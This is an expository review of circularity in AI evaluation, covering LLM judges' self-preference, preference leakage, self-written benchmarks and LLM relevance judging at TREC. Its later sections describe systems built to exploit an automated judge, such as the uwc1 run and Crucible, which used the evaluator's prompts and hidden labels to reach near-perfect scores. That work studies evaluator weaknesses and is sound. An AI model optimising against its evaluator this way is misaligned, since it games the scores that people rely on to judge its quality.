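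Shared errors appear to affect grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade answers from many other models without a reference answer. Every grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

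### The argument that model grading is circular by construction

These measurements treat circularity as a matter of degree. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that it is built into any evaluation in which one language model judges another. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A claim gains support only from a new observation or from a rule of inference that people have validated independently.
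2. A language model's output is a claim and never an observation, however good the model is.
3. A grader's verdict is therefore the same kind of thing as the answer it judges.
4. The evaluation treats the verdict as an observation anyway, and uses it to decide whether the answer is acceptable.

They conclude that the justification is circular because the answer is supported by another claim of the same kind. They say that neither a better grader nor calibration (adjusting the grader to correct its errors) would help, because the result would still be a claim.

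Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem applies only to systems that don't distinguish between tools that observe the world and models that generate text. They accept that a system can avoid the problem by tracking this difference and not counting generated text as an observation.

The premise that a model's output can't serve as an observation is doubtful. A medical test can be wrong too, but its result is evidence because somebody has measured its error rate. The grader from the first section accepted 12 of 20 answers, and 9 of those 12 were right. Only half of all the answers were right, so the grader's approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 75%. Its approval is therefore evidence, although nobody would know that without gold labels.

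Whether the verdict and the answer are the same kind of thing also matters less than the argument supposes. Two human examiners both produce claims, yet one can usefully mark the other's work. Romanchuk and Bondar accept fixed calculations on real data, such as sorting, as a legitimate source of observations, but BM25 and structure from motion are both calculations on real data, and they produced the clearest circular evaluations in this section. Circularity depends on whether the labeller's errors coincide with the system's, rather than on the kind of labeller.

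Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 might take a person more than twenty divisions, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A grader that does the multiplication applies a validated rule, which gives the answer new support by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition. This reply works best for tasks with a definite test of success and is weaker for medical advice or essays, where judging an answer may take as much knowledge as writing it. Even in mathematics, GPT-4 could misgrade a problem it was able to solve, as MT-Bench showed.

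A reference answer or the result of running a program can also give the grader information that the evaluated system didn't have. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition allows for such evidence, since they count database queries and computations as legitimate support. But the outside information has to be independent. If a related model wrote the reference answer, the circularity is in the answer key instead of the grader.

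Some ways of correcting a model's bias as a judge work much better than others. Li and colleagues tested several on GPT-4, which favours models trained on its outputs. Using comparisons that people had already judged, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 before any correction. Changing the instructions or paraphrasing the answers increased it slightly, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting the scores reduced it to 7.3.

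If people label a random sample of a system's outputs, researchers can use these gold labels to estimate the grader's average error on that system and subtract it, whatever caused the error. The labels are new observations, so this method also satisfies the first premise. It has a practical limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, using its marks can at best halve the number of gold labels needed. They make an exception for tasks where checking is substantially easier than answering.

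The argument does have a sound core, which Gorbett and colleagues state more precisely. Suppose two models separately judge two opposite claims, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, each model's answers contradict each other, and a researcher can count a shared error without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and a researcher who didn't know which number was larger couldn't tell from those answers whether both models were right or both were wrong.

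Gorbett and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from verdicts alone how common these consistent errors are, unless they make some assumption about which claims are true. The duplicate labellers in the second section are an example, because their perfect agreement made them look perfectly accurate. The problem is large in practice. On three datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say "yes", 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of these accepted claims false.

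Romanchuk and Bondar are right that calibrating one model against another can't remove the errors they share. Calibrating a model against gold labels can remove them, but only for the kind of system that the labels cover. Newer systems may have learned from the grader since the last check, so Dietz recommends collecting new human judgements on the current systems in every round of evaluation.

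## Evidence that models favour their own answers and their own tests

A grader that ranks its own answer first may be showing self-preference, or it may have written the best answer. Models good enough to be popular graders often write good answers too, so how often a grader picks its own answer is weak evidence of self-preference.

Researchers can separate bias from quality in two ways. With gold labels, they can count how often a grader chose its own answer when that answer was worse. Without gold labels, they can compare the rank a grader gives its own answer with the ranks other graders give the same answer. The answer's quality is the same for every grader, but a disagreement doesn't show which grader is right.

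Much of this research started with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that models judging news summaries favoured their own, and that models better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues object that early tests of this kind did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

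### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on the same set of answers. The study used the 620 questions from doctors in the study by Feng and colleagues (see the third section) and eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered every question, then scored all eight answers to it on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst, without seeing which model had written each one.

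Their main measure is answer rank bias:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other graders do. The published results also include how often each grader placed its own answer above a rival's, and how its scores for its own answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with the other graders' scores. The two columns of average ranks below are derived from the published win rates and rank biases.

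| Model | Average rank from the other graders | Average rank from itself | Answer rank bias | Rivals it ranks below itself | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
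| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Win rates alone would be a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above those of nearly every rival, but the other graders also ranked it first overall. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate but a much larger bias, because the other graders put its answers slightly below the middle.

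Raw scores can hide self-preference, because a grader that scores every answer harshly can still favour its own. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Comparing ranks removes the difference in harshness.

Using ranks slightly overstates the bias, though. A grader that moves its own answer up must move others down, so each model's answers also rank lower with the other graders, which favour their own. With eight models, this effect accounts for an eighth of the average, leaving about 1.07 places of direct self-preference.

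When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking, the bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The bias was positive in every medical specialty, and the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would produce. Longer answers generally ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length, but length alone can't explain the bias because every grader ranked the same answers.

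The researchers also tested conversations by having each of the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Mistral Small 3.1, which was not one of the models being compared, played the patient. The eight models then ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was smaller here, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend with length. The whole study, including the extra checks, used 13,760 judgments.

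The doctors' review was unfinished, so the study has no gold standard for judging how much of each model's bias is error. GPT-5.6 Sol might have noticed real strengths in its answers that seven other graders missed. That seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of nearly three places, especially since Feng and colleagues found that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, rated its own answers highly while its rankings disagreed with the doctors'.

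### How much of the effect comes from hard questions

Gold labels remove that uncertainty, but a study that uses them can mistake guessing for self-preference. Suppose a grader gave a wrong answer to a mathematics question and must now choose between that answer and a correct one. The question is probably hard for the grader, so its choice may be close to a guess. A grader that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time, and a study that counted all those choices as self-preference would report a large bias.

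Roytburg and colleagues control for this with a substitute. They take a question that the grader got wrong and record the probability that it votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the correct answer the same and record the probability again:

self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

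If the grader is merely inaccurate, the two probabilities should be about the same. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that the answer ranks below the alternative in the gold labels. These are some of the results, with the middle figures calculated from the other two.

| Grader and task | Questions | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
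| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 144 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, programming | 45 | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 queries, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, and only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant. The average includes some reductions of more than 100%, where a grader favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Capping those reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

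I would not read this as showing that self-preference is a tenth as important as people thought.

The original measure counted every confused vote as bias, so a large reduction mostly shows how poor that measure was. Where self-preference remains after the control, it can be substantial, and it was more common in larger models, which people are most likely to choose as graders. The control also changed which graders looked most biased. On programming tasks, Qwen 2.5 72B had one of the lowest biases by the original measure and the highest after the control.

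Some of the individual figures are fragile. The 20-point result for Qwen is based on 20 questions. The GPT-4 result appears to reverse the finding of Panickssery and colleagues on summaries, but its quality labels came from GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model. If GPT-5.2 favours GPT-4's style, the GPT-4 summaries that it rated worse may have been unusually bad, which would make GPT-4 less likely to choose them. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future studies use human gold labels.

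They also tested a common remedy, asking the grader to reason step by step before it votes. This reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models and on MMLU.

Confusion could also explain part of the medical result. A grader that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, which is better than a model deserves if its answers usually come last. Qwen 3.8 27B would show its bias of 0.32 places if it had no self-preference but ranked at random on about one question in eight. Confusion does not explain the GPT models' bias. The other graders gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of 4.68, so even completely random ranking would create a bias of only 0.18 places, far below the 2.94 that Ansari and colleagues measured.

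### Revealing or disguising the author

Hiding the authors' names made little difference in the medical study. On 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Most of the preference therefore came from something in the answers, such as their style, format or choice of content.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten models select story elements instead of writing text. Each model chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

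When the source of each selection was hidden, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each grader, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when they excluded two graders that barely distinguished between selections. For each quality, those two gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. This fits the idea that much of the bias in ordinary grading comes from writing style, though judging a list of story elements is an unusual task.

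Chae and colleagues tested the effect of labels by pairing selections that a grader had scored almost equally and describing each one as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true. Six graders both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a second experiment, with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

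These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The medical graders also compared eight answers side by side, which gave them more information than a label alone. The risk is greatest when a system asks a model to review what it has just written and tells it that the work is its own.

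Disguising the style helps in some cases. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers before grading, which roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini judges (see the previous section). Changing only the wording reduced the bias from 17.5% to 11.2%, less than changing the style or format did. For Llama and Gemini judges, changing the wording made almost no difference (18.8% to 18.2%), and changing the style or format reduced the bias only to about 14.5%.

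### Preference leakage: favouring a model's students

A grader can also favour a model trained on the grader's own answers or on those of a related model. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It weakens as the grader becomes less closely related to the model that produced the training answers (see the previous section).

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues collected answers to 30,000 prompts from each of three models, the teachers. They used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a small model, which they call a student. To avoid traces of other teachers, they started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The students then answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two sets of open-ended requests, and each teacher judged its own student's answers against those of another teacher's student.

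| The two teachers, who are also the judges | Bias with Mistral 7B students | Bias with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good on average, a bias of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 does not rule out bias, because the measure compares the two judges with each other. It would also be close to zero if both favoured the same student for the same bad reason.

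The size of the bias depends heavily on how the student learns from the teacher. Training on the teacher's answers produced the 23.6% bias, but training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers produced only 5.2%. Putting a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training, produced none. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other training data, the bias rose with the teacher's share, and they found no safe threshold. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and generally largest for the smallest students.

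A student model can also inherit its teacher's preferences when judging answers. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports that training one model on another's data raised the rate at which the two chose the same answer by up to 13.2%. A student may therefore be a poor choice when researchers want a grader that is independent of its teacher.

Evidence from public leaderboards is thin because few developers say which models' outputs they trained on. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With so few models, other differences between the leaderboards could easily explain these gaps.

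### Tests that a model writes for itself

A model that writes a test can gain an advantage even if nobody uses it as a grader. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests and then take their own and each other's. Some tests were harder than others, so they compared each model with a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

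self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model gets 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 50%. Dividing by the reference average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, so the model's self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias in the study was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. One of the seven models had a self-bias of 0.39 in mathematics, and without that model the mathematics average would have been about 0.056.

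Yuan and colleagues then replaced one part of a human-written test at a time.

| Possible source of the advantage | What they tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The model's questions, with another model rewording and answering them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | Human questions and answers, with the model rewording the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

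Wrong labels clearly have the largest effect in both subjects, because a model is marked correct when it repeats a mistake it made in the test's labels. The three effects probably overlap, since they add up to more than the total self-bias.

Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people to measure the effect of question domain, so the model's errors could have changed that estimate. The training data for some of the seven models also probably included the human-written tests. This would raise those models' scores on the tests and hide part of their self-bias.

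*SILENCER* proposes a remedy of the same name. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and see each other's answers before settling the answer key. The method then combines the models' tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test.

In mathematics, the changes to individual questions reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests reduced it to 0.022, and weighting them reduced it further to 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing questions written by different models, so that only a small share of the questions each model answered were its own. The answer keys became only slightly more accurate, from 87.7% to 89.2% correct when checked with o3-mini.

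Across all the tasks and methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, using about 30% more computation. Self-bias compares models with each other, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the answer key is right. A mistake that every model shares would raise all their scores and leave the self-bias unchanged. The better evidence for the method is that the correlation between its results and those of human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

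### Separating the test writer from the grader

Translation often has no single right answer, so a model may both write the test and grade the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, measured the effect of each role separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training data.

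When a model only wrote the texts, the automatic translation metric MetricX graded the results. When it only graded, the texts came from a human-written collection. The table shows how many places higher (out of three) each model ranked when it supplied that part of the evaluation than when the other models did.

| What the model supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
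| The texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The grades | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

(For Gemini's texts, Xu and colleagues give 0.12 in one place and 0.17 in another.)

Every model gained an advantage from each role, and grading gave a larger one than writing the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that combining the roles amplifies the bias. The combined figure is higher than the one for writing the texts alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is lower than the one for grading alone. The grading experiment used different texts, so the rows can't simply be added together. Competition for places also inflates these figures more than in the medical study. With only three models, about a third of the average difference comes from models dropping in rank when their rivals control the test.

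Some of the advantage came from how the models wrote the texts. When a model wrote a text and its English translation together, the text was easier to translate than when it wrote the text alone. Gemini's average error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the changes for GPT-4.1 and Claude were small. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model writing both versions avoids sentences it can't translate. When asked for the text alone, all three models still favoured themselves in both languages tested.

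Repetitive writing was another cause. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, a sequence of four words recurred at least ten times. Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied. Using the varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it for Gemini (from 0.40 to 0.25) or Claude (from 0.69 to 0.60), and barely changed it for GPT-4.1.

The bias was much smaller for translation out of English, where the models' source texts were more alike. The three models also ranked a group of weaker open models in the same order. A test written and graded by a leading model may therefore be good enough for comparing weaker systems, even if it is unsuitable for comparing that model with its closest rivals.

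### Dropping the questions that one model solves

Researchers often make a test harder by removing every question that an existing model answers correctly. This creates the opposite bias, against that model and any model that makes similar mistakes.

Suppose three models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers drop the 700 that model A solved.

| | Right on the 700 dropped questions | Right on the 300 remaining questions | Score on the full test | Score on the harder test |
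|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| A's relative | 630 | 70 | 70% | 23% |
| An unrelated model | 550 | 150 | 70% | 50% |

The two models do equally well on the full test, but the unrelated model scores more than twice as high as A's relative on the harder one. A weaker unrelated model that solved 480 of the dropped questions and 120 of the others would score 60% on the full test and 40% on the harder one, so it would also beat A's relative on the harder test. If A took the harder test again, it might solve a few questions because a model's answers vary between runs, but it would still be at a severe disadvantage.

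Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If 20 of the original 1,000 keys were wrong and A answered those questions correctly, all 20 would count as failures and stay in the test. They would make up 2% of the full test but nearly 7% of the harder one.

Researchers can reduce the problem by filtering with models they don't plan to compare, or by dropping only questions that several unrelated models solve. They can also report scores on the unfiltered questions to show whether the filter changed the ranking.

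### Rebuilding the answer key with another model family

If one model wrote the answer key, researchers can have a model from another family write a second key for a sample of the questions, without seeing the first. They then score every system on that sample with both keys. If each key favours systems from the same family as the model that wrote it, the ranking depends on which model wrote the key, and people need to settle the disagreements between the keys.

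*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this check when studying whether models can recognise words they fail to produce. Each model read a definition and tried to name the word. The study used Qwen 2.5 72B to decide which answers to accept, and also tested it alongside three smaller Qwen models and two Llama models.

Llama 3.1 70B rebuilt the key for 299 English items. Its key was identical to Qwen's for 61% of them, and for another 28% it accepted every answer that Qwen's key accepted, plus others. Using the new key changed 5.4 to 7.4% of the labels that recorded a model's failure to produce a word. The new key also accepted the most common answer on 9 to 28% of the items that a model had originally failed. That share was highest for Llama models, as one would expect if a key favours the phrasing of the model that wrote it.

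The Chinese keys differed more. Only 29% of 300 were identical, and 17 to 26% of the failure labels changed. The choice of key affected individual scores more than the study's main finding, which held in both languages. With the new keys, for every word that models could neither produce nor recognise, there were still at least 5.8 in English and 2.9 in Chinese that they failed to produce but did recognise.

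The check can miss errors that both model families share. In the same study, Xia and colleagues needed definitions that fit only one word, so they had Qwen approve or reject each one. Llama reviewed a sample of 400 English definitions and, judging by the published agreement rates, rejected only about 3% of those that Qwen had approved. Three graduate students reviewed a much smaller sample and, by majority, rejected 6 of the 13 English definitions that Qwen had approved.

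## Search systems built from the model that judges them

A search engine and a relevance judge both estimate how useful a document is for a query, so one language model can do both jobs. A team that ranks its results with the same model that judges them will probably score well, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain people would notice.

### How TREC ranks search systems

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is an evaluation campaign that the US standards agency NIST has held every year since 1992. The organisers publish a collection of documents and a set of queries, and each team sends back one or more runs. A run is a system's ranked results for every query.

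In one part of the 2024 campaign, the collection held 113.5 million short passages, far too many for people to label. TREC therefore uses pooling, in which the organisers merge the top results from every run (the top 20 in this case) and human assessors label only the passages in that pool. The 2024 pools averaged 360 passages per query. Assessors grade each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it).

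A common score, nDCG, divides each passage's grade by log₂(rank + 1), so that good passages count for more near the top. It then divides the sum of the results by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Pooling tied the labels to the participating systems long before language models could act as judges. Scoring usually treats an unlabelled passage as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for a good passage that no participant ranked highly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) discusses this problem. Researchers measure the bias by removing the passages that only one team contributed, then rescoring that team as if it had not taken part to see how far its score falls. On TREC's early collections the fall was usually small. People also assigned the grades themselves, so the participating systems had no influence over them.

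To test a cheaper way of labelling, researchers rank the same runs with both sets of labels and compare the rankings using Kendall's tau. Suppose one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other is A, B, D, C. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2.

### UMBRELA, a model that labels relevance

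Microsoft has used language models alongside human labellers to evaluate its Bing search engine since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the method as open-source software. It gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and the four grades. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is before choosing a grade.

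On data from five earlier TREC campaigns, UMBRELA's grades agreed only modestly with the assessors' (kappa was 0.31 to 0.37), but its rankings of systems agreed closely with theirs (tau was 0.87 to 0.94). This can happen because a system's score averages over dozens of queries, so errors that affect every system about equally have little effect on the ranking. But the human labels for those campaigns were already public, so GPT-4o might have seen some of them in training.

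Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, 2024) largely removed that doubt by running UMBRELA during the 2024 campaign, on queries taken from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. They compared 77 runs from 19 teams on 27 queries for which assessors had labelled the whole pool. Tau was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 results and 0.94 over the top 100. The rankings agreed much less on single queries, where tau averaged 0.55 over the top 20.

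UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. On average, it gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 110 passages per query, while the assessors gave those grades to 84. For a query about how Marius changed Rome, it gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him. The assessor had marked that list irrelevant.

The study also tested two hybrid methods. In one, people read only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded 0, and in the other they also saw its grades and could change them. Neither method seemed to bring the system rankings closer to the fully human ranking, but the comparison is rough because each method covered different queries. The study concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking systems in campaigns like this one.

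### Less agreement about the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Tau was 0.89 over 75 systems but 0.51 over the 20 ranked highest by human labels.

Weak systems inflate the overall tau. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order about 153 of them differently. The best 20 systems form only 190 pairs, but their tau of 0.51 means that about 47 are ordered differently. The top 20 therefore account for 7% of the pairs but about 30% of the disagreements. Many of the other pairs include a very weak system that almost any judge could spot. Adding more weak systems would raise tau without making the judge any better at separating the good ones.

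Tau would probably be lower among the top systems with any labeller, because their scores are close and, with only 27 queries, chance can easily change their order. Nobody had a second group of assessors label the same queries, so we don't know how well two human rankings would agree about the best 20. Still, a researcher with a new method usually has to show that it beats the strongest existing ones, and a tau of 0.51 is poor support for that claim.

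In the most striking disagreement, a run called uwc1 came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human ones. The WaterlooClarke team had designed the run to produce such a gap. The team merged the top 20 results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so producing the gap didn't require knowing the evaluator's exact wording.

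### Using the judge to reorder results

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the judge. They sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the reordered runs twice, once with the same grades and once with human labels.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a system returns four passages in the order C, A, D, B. The judge grades A, B, C and D as 1, 3, 0 and 2, while a person grades them 2, 3, 0 and 0. These are the nDCG scores if the four passages are the whole pool:

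| Order of results | Scored with the judge's grades | Scored with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original: C, A, D, B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sorted by the judge: B, D, A, C | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The new order is much better for the person searching. But the judge's score is perfect even though the passage in second place is useless.

The simulation with the TREC runs had both effects. Sorting by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the runs' scores under human labels. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. The two rankings also agreed less than before:

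| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | – | −0.40 |

The clearest change is in the best 60, where the share of reversed pairs rose from 8% to 18%. The negative figure for the best 5 is weaker evidence because it rests on only ten pairs, seven of which the two rankings ordered differently. Sorting every run with the same grades also made the systems more alike, which makes any two rankings of them less likely to match. The simulation gave every team the evaluator's actual labels, which a real team would normally have to approximate.

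WaterlooClarke's other run, uwc2, used a language model's grades to reorder the track's baseline results. This moved the baseline from 9th place to 4th by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. The improvement under human labels is a strong argument for using the judge as a component of a search system.

### Systems that know the evaluator's secrets

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a system could gain from knowing more about its evaluator. Systems wrote long reports with citations in response to 19 requests. The evaluator, Auto-ARGUE, uses Llama 3.3 70B to check how many "nuggets" (key facts) a report covers and whether the cited documents support its sentences. People wrote the nuggets, usually 10 to 20 per request, without help from a model.

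The researchers built a system called Crucible that works in a similar way. It writes its own nuggets from the documents it finds, extracts sentences that cover them and assembles a report. They then gave it two kinds of secret:

- **The evaluator's prompts.** Crucible used them to discard sentences that would fail the evaluator's checks. Filtering out unsupported citations raised the citation score by 18 to 20%. Filtering for nuggets raised the number of nuggets per sentence, but usually lowered the share of human nuggets covered, since a filter can only remove text.
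- **The human nuggets.** Crucible used these instead of its own, and the share it covered rose by 44 to 59%.

With both secrets, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

A system that has the exam questions should do well, so the near-perfect scores are best read as an upper limit. A system might also guess some of the questions without a leak. Crucible produced one of the human nuggets this way, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

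The experiment doesn't show how much better the reports were for readers, because Auto-ARGUE produced all the scores. The researchers compared one pair of reports themselves and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one found the filtered citations more faithful.

Early results from TREC 2025 are more informative. On a track scored by Auto-ARGUE, filtering citations raised Crucible's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the approaches were then almost tied. On another track, where people checked the citations, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, but we would expect this pattern if filtering had left the automatic score unable to distinguish the approaches.

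The same campaign showed circularity among real submissions. On the RAGTIME track, ten of the 59 runs used Crucible with a Llama model. The DoGMaTiQ study described earlier scored all 59 with automatically written nuggets and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human-written nuggets. The tau of 0.73 given earlier was for nuggets written by Claude. When Llama wrote the nuggets, the Crucible runs got inflated scores and tau fell to 0.32. Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the person making the request, so circularity may not explain the whole drop.

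### The adoption loop

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how an accurate judge can become unreliable without anyone cheating:

1. Researchers compare a model judge with human assessors on the systems of the day, find that they agree, and approve the judge.
2. Builders discover that the judge's signal improves their systems, by human standards too. They use it to reorder results, filter training data or decide what a report should cover.
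3. As more builders do this, the leaderboard fills with systems that share the judge's signal.
4. The original check covered systems that didn't share it, so the check no longer applies. The judge now partly rewards resemblance to itself, and a worse system can win. Other builders may then copy that system.

The first two steps have happened with UMBRELA, and the ten Crucible runs suggest that the third has begun. The evidence for the fourth is thinner, consisting mainly of the simulation by Clarke and Dietz and the inflated scores on RAGTIME, neither of which follows a leaderboard over several years. In the simulation, systems improved by human standards when they adopted the judge. The first harm from the loop is therefore likely to be that researchers can't tell which further changes help, rather than that search results get worse.

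Dietz also suggests that a judge may stop distinguishing between the best systems even if none of them copies it. A judge's scores can only reflect differences that it detects, so once every leading system satisfies its checks, their scores will bunch together. This would look much like circularity on a leaderboard, but it couldn't be fixed by replacing a component copied from the judge.

### Which safeguards can builders copy?

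Dietz argues in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* that builders can copy any safeguard inside an evaluator and optimise against it. Her examples include panels of judges, varied prompts, judges from other model families and hidden labels.

The argument works well for methods, because a builder can run a panel as easily as an evaluator can, and uwc1 did well despite using a different prompt. Changing the model family helped on RAGTIME, but Li and colleagues expect that running Crucible with Claude would inflate its scores under Claude's nuggets in the same way.

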